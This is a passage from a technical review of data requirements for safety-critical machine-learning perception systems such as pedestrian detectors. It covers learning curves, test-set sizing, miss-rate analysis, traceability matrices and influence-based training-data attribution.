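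*A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) proposes a piecewise power law, which estimated the data needed more accurately than a single power law in most of the paper's tests. But learning curves don't always follow a smooth formula. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a database of learning curves for classification tasks, disputes an earlier conclusion that the large majority are well behaved. Some models get worse as data are added, and others improve slowly before improving quickly. A forecast from the early part of such a curve can be badly wrong.

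The curve may also have a lower limit. Results of 4 and 3 per cent fit a power law that eventually reaches 1 per cent, but they fit just as well with a curve that never falls below 1.5 per cent. The limit could exist because some people are invisible to the camera in the dark. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) advises developers close to such a limit to look for new features instead of new examples. For the cart, that might mean adding a heat-sensing camera.

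The survey also points out that an ordinary learning curve assumes new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. The curve can show how many more images of the usual mixture the cart needs, but not how many images should include a person at night in rain.

*Slice Tuner* (2020) addresses this by fitting a separate power-law curve to each part of the data, called a slice. For each slice, it trains on 10 random subsets of different sizes, measures the loss, and fits the curve. It then uses the curves to decide how much data to collect for each slice. However, in one slice of a dataset of clothing pictures, curves fitted when the slice was small differed most from the later ones, so the paper recommends updating the curves as data arrive. The estimates matter most for rare, dangerous conditions, but these start as the smallest slices, so their estimates are the least reliable.

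#### How much data a condition needs for testing

There is a firmer basis for the size of test sets. Patel and Jung calculate the minimum number of independent units needed to show, with error probability $\delta'$, that the share of wrong detections among those a detector accepts stays below a limit $\alpha$ in a given condition:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Their method first selects a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections, then tests it on separate data. With a limit of 1 per cent and their error probabilities of 0.05 for selection and 0.025 for testing, each condition needs at least 299 units for selection and 368 for testing. These minimums are enough only if no wrong detection is accepted.

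Each unit has to be a whole recorded sequence, and the nuScenes data that Patel and Jung used had only 9 to 12 rain sequences in each part. With 12 sequences, nobody could demonstrate a limit lower than about 26 per cent. They reached a verdict on whether the limit was met in 168 of their 240 comparisons when they counted frames as if they were independent, but in only 5 when they counted sequences.

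A data requirement for testing in rain should specify hundreds of separate recordings, a number the team can justify with a short calculation. There seems to be no similar calculation for training data, because the number of examples a network needs depends on the network and on how hard the condition is to learn.

### From miss rates back to data

Since the numbers are uncertain, teams have to revise their data requirements after seeing how models perform. For the pedestrian crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues broke down their detector's log-average miss rate by the pedestrian's height in the image and by how much of the person was hidden:

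| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

Occlusion raised the miss rate at every size, but small size raised it far more. With the camera assumed earlier, an adult 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall, just below the smallest size in the table. At that distance, where the car must decide whether to stop, the miss rate could therefore be higher than 46.78 per cent.

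The original requirements specified a "sufficient range" of distances and of occlusion. These results suggest a more specific requirement, such as "The development data shall contain at least 2,000 pedestrians between 40 and 75 pixels tall, from at least 100 crossings, including at least 500 who are more than 25 per cent hidden." These figures are only a starting point, and the team would have to justify them with trial models.

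A shortage of data is a plausible cause, since the audit of JAAD found that most of its pedestrians are very close to the car, but the table doesn't prove it. A person 50 pixels tall covers about a sixteenth of the area of one 200 pixels tall, so the image contains much less information about the smaller person, and any detector would probably do worse. The network might also lose small details in its early layers. Labelling errors are another possibility, because an error of three pixels hardly matters for a large box but can make a correct detection of a small person count as a miss.

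The largest pedestrians also fit the explanation poorly. If having many nearby people in the data made nearby people easy to detect, the miss rate should keep falling with size, but it rises again above 400 pixels. Gauerhof and colleagues don't give the number of pedestrians in each row, so very large ones may be rare too.

Their results for snow are also hard to interpret. Compared with the dataset as a whole, the miss rate in snow was lower for small, unobstructed pedestrians, at 39.30 per cent, but higher for mostly hidden pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, at 32.21 per cent. The snow was only lying on the ground, and the images came from five locations, so the apparent effect of snow may be due to a particular street.

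To distinguish between these explanations, the developers could discard images until the development data had equal numbers of small and large pedestrians, then retrain the detector with several seeds and evaluate it on the same test set. If it still missed small pedestrians six times as often as large ones, their number in the development data would not be the main cause. The developers could also double the number of small pedestrians and see whether the miss rate fell. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest a less careful rule for groups of people, which is to collect more images of groups if the detector does worse on them. People in groups often hide one another, so more images might not solve the problem.

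### Searching for weak conditions

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process for finding weak conditions with data metrics:

1. Choose a metric of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the type of defect it addresses.
2. Measure it, and add new test data if the result is below its target.
3. Run the model on the new data and see whether a measure such as the miss rate gets worse.
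4. If necessary, choose another metric and repeat.

They tried this on a stop-sign classifier and on a network that marks railway tracks in images. The stop-sign classifier missed 3.33 per cent of signs in the initial test data, a public set of German road signs. The conditions covered did not include snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6 per cent.

The railway case shows that a high coverage figure can be misleading. The labels covered 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.71 per cent, but the weather in the test images was only sunny, rainy or cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the network's mean intersection over union fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. They had calculated coverage from a list of labels they selected by hand, and they recommend adding every label relevant to the operating domain.

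The process is a good way to identify possible problems, but its third step uses the wrong measure of success. Sahu and Carlan treat a drop in performance as a sign that the new data are effective, although almost any damage to an image will cause one. Random noise reduced the railway network's score to below 5 per cent. The stop-sign network had a miss rate of 98.33 per cent on synthetic images designed to produce missing patterns of activity inside it. These results matter for safety only if a camera could produce similar images, and Sahu and Carlan agree that developers should check this for artificial attacks. A team that kept only images that lowered the score would also discard evidence that the model performs well under a newly covered condition.

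Sahu and Carlan also did not retrain either network on the new images. They designed the process for test data and say that its benefits for training would have to be judged case by case. Snow belongs in the stop-sign test data because the system is meant to work in all weather, but the case study doesn't show whether adding snow to the training data would bring the miss rate back down.

### If the model is verified separately

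A team that could test its finished model thoroughly would not need to infer the model's safety from its training data, which is why AMLAS requires separate verification. If the verified miss rate is low enough in every condition, it hardly matters whether the 500 night images were sufficient.

Verification needs good data requirements of its own. Paterson and colleagues' template for the verification argument includes the claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each safety requirement in the operating context. The test images must come from a suitable camera, have accurate labels and include enough independent examples of each condition. A mistake shared by the development and verification data requirements is particularly dangerous. If nobody thought of people lying on the ground, the developers will not train for them and the verification team may not test for them.

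Testing every combination of conditions thoroughly is also too expensive, so some will be almost untested. For these, the safety case relies partly on the argument that the model learned from suitable examples. Underspecification makes this argument weak, since another model trained on the same examples might behave differently, but the safety case would be weaker still if the training data had no such examples.

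Data requirements can also make a successful verification more convincing by increasing the share of submitted models that are satisfactory. Suppose verification passes every satisfactory model and, by luck, 5 per cent of unsatisfactory ones. Developers who keep submitting unsatisfactory models will eventually get one through. If only one in 20 submitted models is satisfactory, about half of those that pass are unsatisfactory. If half of the submitted models are satisfactory, 95 per cent of those that pass are satisfactory.

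This benefit depends on data requirements making models more likely to pass, which few of the published examples measure. A team could measure it by training models on datasets that meet a requirement and on otherwise similar datasets that don't, then comparing how many pass. The SMIRK developers' experiments with images of cylinders came closest to this comparison.

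## Tracing data requirements to hazards and to model behaviour

Engineers can try to trace a data requirement up to a hazard and down to something the model does because of the data. The upward links run through a series of written requirements, and a team can record them much as it would for ordinary software. Engineers cannot follow the downward links through training, because training blends the effects of many examples into every weight.

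For the factory cart, the upward chain might look like this:

| Level | Statement | Reason for the link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The cart is heading for a person and can no longer stop in time. | |
| System safety requirement | The cart stops at least 1 metre short of a person in its path. | Stopping short prevents the hazard. |
| Allocated requirement | The detector reports the person before the distance falls to 3 metres. | The cart covers 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking. |
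| ML safety requirement | The model misses no more than 1 in 100 people within 3 metres. | The team judges the remaining risk acceptable. |
| Data requirement | The development data contain at least 500 images of a person within 3 metres, at night and in rain. | The miss rate of trial models levels off before 500 images. |

If the factory fits brakes that are twice as strong, the braking distance halves and the 3-metre figure falls to 2.5 metres. An engineer can calculate this only because the table gives the reasons for the figure. A link alone between the two requirements would show that the figure needs checking, but not how to recalculate it.

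### Links in the standard and in published examples

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. The dataset lifecycle must also account for changes in the AI safety requirements, so developers have to keep the links up to date.

At the level above dataset requirements, the standard requires developers to trace each refined AI safety requirement to an allocated safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. They must also justify why the requirement is reasonable. In Hawkins's summary, the clause on tracing dataset requirements doesn't require a justification, so a table of links alone might comply.

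Such links can be weak, as his stop-sign example shows. He describes all five data requirements as an encoding of the two ML safety requirements, but only the one on combinations of conditions refers to a particular ML safety requirement. The two relevance requirements come from the car's camera and operating domain instead. That is a valid source, but a table with columns only for ML safety requirements could not record it.

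The lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues has a better format. Its table traces the system's safety requirement through the perception software and the learned component to the model, with references to the paragraphs that justify most of the links. A reader can therefore look up the reason for a link and disagree with it.

Some of the references in the table are wrong. The one for the model's accuracy requirement (0.889) is to a paragraph marked J1 in the subsection on model requirements, but the only J1 is in the previous subsection, beside a sentence about correct detections that doesn't mention accuracy. Another reference links the limit on consecutive frames without a detection to the model's position error, but the cited paragraph derives the position error from a different requirement. An assessor could find these small mistakes in an hour, but only because the table gives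 references instead of plain ticks.

The table goes only as far as the model because Shahbeigi and colleagues left dataset requirements to future work. They expect their division of the operating conditions to help derive requirements for dataset completeness, relevance and balance.

Abbaspour and colleagues map each AI safety requirement and each aspect of the operational design domain (ODD) to dataset requirements. They then link the dataset requirements to measures with pass and fail criteria, and those measures to test results. Reviewers check that every dataset requirement is linked to an AI system requirement. The links from dataset requirements to test results are easy to follow, but the three sample dataset requirements (2,200 test frames, 10,000 annotated images and a 70 per cent limit on occlusion) appear without the AI system requirements they come from.

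They also use "traceability" to mean having what is needed to reconstruct how a dataset was used. They assess nine datasets, simulators, tools and studies, and credit all of them with explicit evidence of this. KITTI qualifies, although its creators made it as a research benchmark and not to control the hazards of a particular car. Knowing where an image came from is useful, but it doesn't explain why the dataset needs that image.

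Audits can have the same limitation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a requirement traceability matrix among the evidence in a safety case for Wayve's AV2.0. An audit checks the matrix for traceability and alignment with the project's goals. But AV2.0 uses a single neural network for all driving tasks, so engineers have no separate pedestrian detector to assign a requirement to. Requirements about pedestrians and stop signs both trace to the same weights. An audit can confirm that every row of the matrix is filled in without establishing whether either requirement influenced the network.

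### SMIRK's traceability matrix

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a complete matrix for an emergency-braking system, with 12 ML requirements as rows and 19 data requirements as columns. A mark means the data requirement addresses the ML requirement at least partly.

| ML requirement | Marks (out of 19) |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios | 18 |
| Reject false positives that do not resemble the training data | 4 |
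| Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy | 5 |
| Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | 1 |
| Limit false detections to 0.1% per image | 7 |
| Limit misses within sequences of five images | 0 |
| Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres | 4 |
| Process at least 10 images per second | 0 |
| Four robustness requirements (all situations in the ODD, pose, size, appearance) | 7 each |

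The 18 marks in the top row carry almost no information. The requirement in that row sets, among other things, how long before a collision the detector must respond. If the developers changed that time, following the matrix would mean rechecking 18 of the 19 data requirements, including the rule that a labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian, which has nothing to do with timing.

The four robustness rows have marks in the same seven columns, so an assessor will find the same data listed for recognising small people as for recognising people in unusual clothes. Some overlap is natural, because a varied set of pedestrians helps with both, but a pedestrian's pace has little to do with clothing. It would be surprising if four separate analyses had produced identical results.

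The limits on missed pedestrians are also hard to reconcile. A detector that finds pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy misses about 7 per cent of them, so two of the rows set nearly the same limit over different distances, yet one row has five marks and the other has one. Distance, pose and occlusion surely affect misses within 50 metres as well as within 80.

The matrix is more useful for finding gaps. Testing the limit on misses within sequences of five images requires continuous sequences, but according to the paper, this limit is unrelated to the data requirements. SMIRK's simulator produces continuous sequences at 10 images per second, yet no data requirement covers them. If another team replaced the simulated data with a collection of photographs, the new dataset could meet every data requirement and still be useless for this test. The empty row for processing speed, by contrast,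 is reasonable.

The row on sequences also lacks a link found in the crossing example, on which SMIRK's requirements are based. That example requires a correct label on every pedestrian because of its limit on missed frames. SMIRK has versions of both requirements, but its matrix does not connect them.

The data requirement that the dataset contain both positive and negative examples has no column. The developers added it largely for assessors, so perhaps nobody had a source to link it to. The limit on false detections would have been an obvious source, and the developers' own experiments with images of cylinders would have justified the link.

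Links to tests can also go out of date. The SMIRK developers measure the detector's performance separately on partly hidden pedestrians and link this test to the fourth completeness requirement, but that requirement concerns viewing angles, and occlusion is the sixth. Occlusion is fourth in the crossing example, and the developers inserted two requirements ahead of it, so they probably forgot to update the number. A requirements tool with permanent identifiers would have prevented this.

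An assessor can therefore use such a matrix to look for omissions, but a mark is only weak evidence that a data requirement supports an ML requirement. The developers could replace each mark with a sentence, such as "People 100 metres away look small, so these images are needed for the size requirement." This would take longer, and they would probably delete some of the 18 marks when they tried to explain them.

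### Raising the speed from 60 to 80 km/h

The crossing example of Gauerhof and colleagues is a good test of what links are worth when something changes. Their car has a top speed of 60 km/h and must identify pedestrians at 50 metres. Suppose the manufacturer raises the top speed to 80 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the new distance would be

$$50 \times \left(\frac{80}{60}\right)^2 \approx 89 \text{ metres}.$$

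This assumes that all 50 metres are for braking. At the braking rate Gauerhof and colleagues state, the car needs 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 44 metres from 80 km/h. If the other 25 metres are 1.5 seconds of reaction time, they increase to 33 metres at 80 km/h, and the total is 78. If they are a fixed safety gap, the total is 69. We can't tell which of the three figures is right from the documented reason for the 50 metres, so a link to that reason isn't enough to update the requirement.

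On the most cautious figure, a pedestrian at the new distance appears 56 per cent as tall as before. With the 50-degree camera assumed earlier, an adult's image height falls from 47 pixels to 26, and that of a child 1 metre tall falls from 27 to 15.

The documented links lead from the 50 metres to one data requirement, the range of distances. Its wording doesn't even need to change, since it asks for distances "up to that required" for the car's decision. A tool that looked only for edited text would miss it. An engineer who thought through the consequences would reopen several others:

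| Data requirement | What the team has to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Range of distances | The data need people at 89 metres, or at 100 if the car takes half a second to confirm a detection. |
| Range of occlusion | The data need people who are both distant and partly hidden. |
| Environmental factors | Fog with 70 metres of visibility leaves enough warning at 60 km/h but not at 80. Motion blur may also be worse. |
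| Every pedestrian labelled | If labellers ignored anyone under 25 pixels tall, they have to go back and label distant children. |
| Boxes no more than 10 per cent too large | For the width of a distant adult, 10 per cent is now less than one pixel. |
| Comparable numbers for each feature | Very small pedestrians need their own count. |
| Types of crossing | Faster roads may have different crossings. |

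The team may also need a better camera. For an adult at 89 metres to appear 47 pixels tall again with the same field of view, the images would have to be about 2,280 pixels wide instead of 1,280. The team would then have to reconsider the requirement on image format and justify or replace every image from the old camera.

More data cannot solve every problem. With the stereo camera described earlier, an error of a tenth of a pixel causes a distance error that grows from about 1.5 metres at 50 metres to 4.8 metres at 89 metres. The engineers would have to change the sensor or relax the 50-centimetre limit on position error, so work on the data requirements can lead to changes in the system or its safety requirements, as well as the reverse.

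ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report to the people responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space. For example, if the detector worked only up to 60 metres, the same scaling would permit a top speed of about 66 km/h.

The team will also have to retrain the existing detector unless tests show that it detects such small figures well enough, which seems unlikely. The detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained already did badly on pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall, and they reported no results for smaller ones.

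When engineers change one constant in an ordinary program, trace links help them choose which tests to repeat. Retraining a model changes weights throughout the network, so a detector that has learned to find people at 89 metres might have become worse at finding people nearby in the rain. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that developers have already verified, and they cite the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The team therefore has to repeat all the model's tests, including those for requirements that did not change.

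### Where the downward chain breaks

NASA notes that in a traceable software project, a test engineer can work upward from a failed test and find out whether an incomplete or unclear requirement caused the defect. If the cart's detector misses a crouching person, the engineer can easily link the failed test to the ML safety requirement and to any data requirement on posture, but it is hard to establish whether the data caused the failure.

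SMIRK's detector illustrates the difficulty. It has about 7.5 million weights, and its developers trained it on roughly 111,000 images in batches of eight, going through the whole set ten times. That makes about 139,000 updates, each of which can adjust every weight a little. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus the sum of these adjustments, so no weight corresponds to a particular image, let alone to the requirement that led someone to collect that image.

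Training-data attribution attempts to recover some of this information. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes the goal as tracing a model's prediction back to its training data by scoring each training example's importance to that prediction. Under the stricter definition in *MAGIC* (2025), a method must also predict how the model's behaviour would change if developers changed the training data.

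#### The influence formula

Give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. Let $f$ be the trained model's loss on one test image, such as the image of the crouching person. If developers remove a set of examples $S$ and retrain, the predicted change is

$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Each derivative is the influence of one example. If 50 images of people bending down each have an influence of −0.002, removing all of them should raise the loss on the test image by 0.1.

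The classical way to calculate an influence is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$, is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the network's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into a change in the weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ then converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction, which is rarely true of a large network.

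$H$ is also very large. For SMIRK's 7.5 million weights, it would have about 56 trillion entries and take up some 225 terabytes, so researchers avoid constructing it in full. The experiments in *Integrated Influence* (2025), for example, use an iterative method to reduce the memory needed.

#### Accuracy and cost

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of data attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they train models on many random subsets of the data, record each model's output on a test example, and calculate the rank correlation between these outputs and the ones the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly. The score would still be 1 if every predicted change were ten times too small, so a high score doesn't show that a method can predict a miss rate.

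Measuring the score requires retraining a model many times. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) uses 100 retrained models for each evaluation dataset. *ExPLAIND* (2025) retrains a small network for handwritten digits on 1,000 random subsets and tests several subset sizes, but uses only one size for a larger image model because of the computation required.

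Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, report that the older approximations often agree poorly with the results of actually retraining a network. MAGIC differentiates the test loss backwards through the entire training run, and its predictions of the effect of removing data are nearly perfect. However, each test prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much compute as training the model. If training takes ten hours, explaining 1,000 missed pedestrians one by one would take about 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, on the same hardware.

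Several methods reduce the computation required, though none of the tests described here involved a pedestrian detector. *ExPLAIND* calculated its scores for the digit network in 170 seconds, compared with 114 and 100 seconds for two established methods. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does most of the computation during training, after which each prediction needs only two ordinary evaluations of the network. Chen and colleagues estimate the influences on many predictions from a limited number of passes. In tests on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, each of their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives on the objective it was designed for.

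### Influence scores as trace links

Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of predictions. A team could therefore average the loss over all the test images for one ML safety requirement and use one pass to find every training example's influence on that average. It could then add up the influence scores of the images collected for each data requirement. For SMIRK, ten passes would cover every row that has a mark, and these totals could replace many of the marks.

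Such a table would be interesting, but its numbers wouldn't be trace links in the usual sense, because an influence score belongs to a single training run. Chen and colleagues keep all the randomness in training fixed, so that the same data always produce the same model. If the team retrains with a new random seed, the scores may change even though the requirements haven't. A trace link should stay the same after retraining, because it records why the team wanted the data.

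Attribution also can't score images that are missing from the dataset. If the dataset has no pictures of people crouching, the most influential images for the failed test might show sacks and bins that labellers correctly left unmarked. A perceptive engineer might guess from these what is missing, but the scores won't show the missing data requirement. This limitation matters because omissions are the most important faults in many of the published examples.

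Another problem is that the formula is a straight-line estimate. It should work for small changes to the dataset, but testing a data requirement may mean removing a whole category of images. Suppose a detector's miss rate at night follows a power law, and falls from 4 to 3 per cent as the number of night images rises from 500 to 1,000. If the team removes 100 of the 1,000 images, the straight-line estimate of the miss rate is 3.12 per cent and the true rate is 3.13. If it removes 900, the estimate is 4.1 per cent and the true rate is 7.8. The usual accuracy score may not reveal this error, because researchers calculate it on random subsets, which still contain some images of every common kind.

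Some data requirements don't single out particular images that a team could remove. The limit on the size of labelled boxes applies to the whole dataset, so a team would have to change the labels and retrain to see its effect. The formula also requires a smoothly varying quantity such as the loss, while a safety requirement is stated in terms of misses. A small increase in loss might cause no misses, or it might push many borderline detections below the threshold.

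Attribution is more promising as a way to investigate failures. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* uses influence scores to find mislabelled images of digits. If a mislabelled image is among the strongest influences on a model's failure to detect a pedestrian, the team has found a possible cause and a label worth correcting, even if the score is only roughly right.

Attribution could also help a team decide which trace links to test by experiment. For a detector as small as SMIRK's, the team could remove the relevant images, retrain ten times with different seeds, and compare the results with ten models trained on the full dataset. If removing every image of a partly hidden pedestrian made no difference, the link between occlusion and robustness would be in doubt. The team would first have to check that the test could have detected a difference, since fewer than 0.6 per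 cent of SMIRK's internal test images show a pedestrian the developers count as partly hidden.
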